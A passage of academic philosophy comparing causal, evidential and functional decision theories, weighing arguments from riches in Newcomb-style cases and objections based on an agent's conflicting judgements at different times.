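These rows match the advice of CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory, except for the problem Wells found with the causal decision theorist's baseball bets. Each theory comes out best when its own followers decide what to compare. Schwarz prefers to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, but he admits he can't justify this without assuming something like CDT. He thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT are in the same position, and concludes that arguments from riches "always beg the question".

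In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe, the two-boxer, eventually connects rationality with riches by judging rationality by the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. But this measure doesn't count the million that a one-boxer finds, because the one-boxer didn't cause it to be there. Erica, who defends one-boxing, has no reason to accept a measure that excludes it.

Some objections to a decision theory compare its advice at one time with its advice at another, so they don't rely on a rival theory's standard. Rachel would pay on Thursday to stop herself from following CDT on Monday. In Wells's case, an evidential decision theorist pays $2,000 to stop herself from following EDT once she has seen the light. Each agent's own theory tells her that her future choice would be a mistake.

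These complaints still assume that the earlier judgement has authority over the later one. Joyce denies this in Rachel's case, and an evidential decision theorist can likewise say that, once she has seen the light, she should choose using what she has learned from it. Alphabetical decision theory has no such conflicts, because alphabetical order doesn't change over time.
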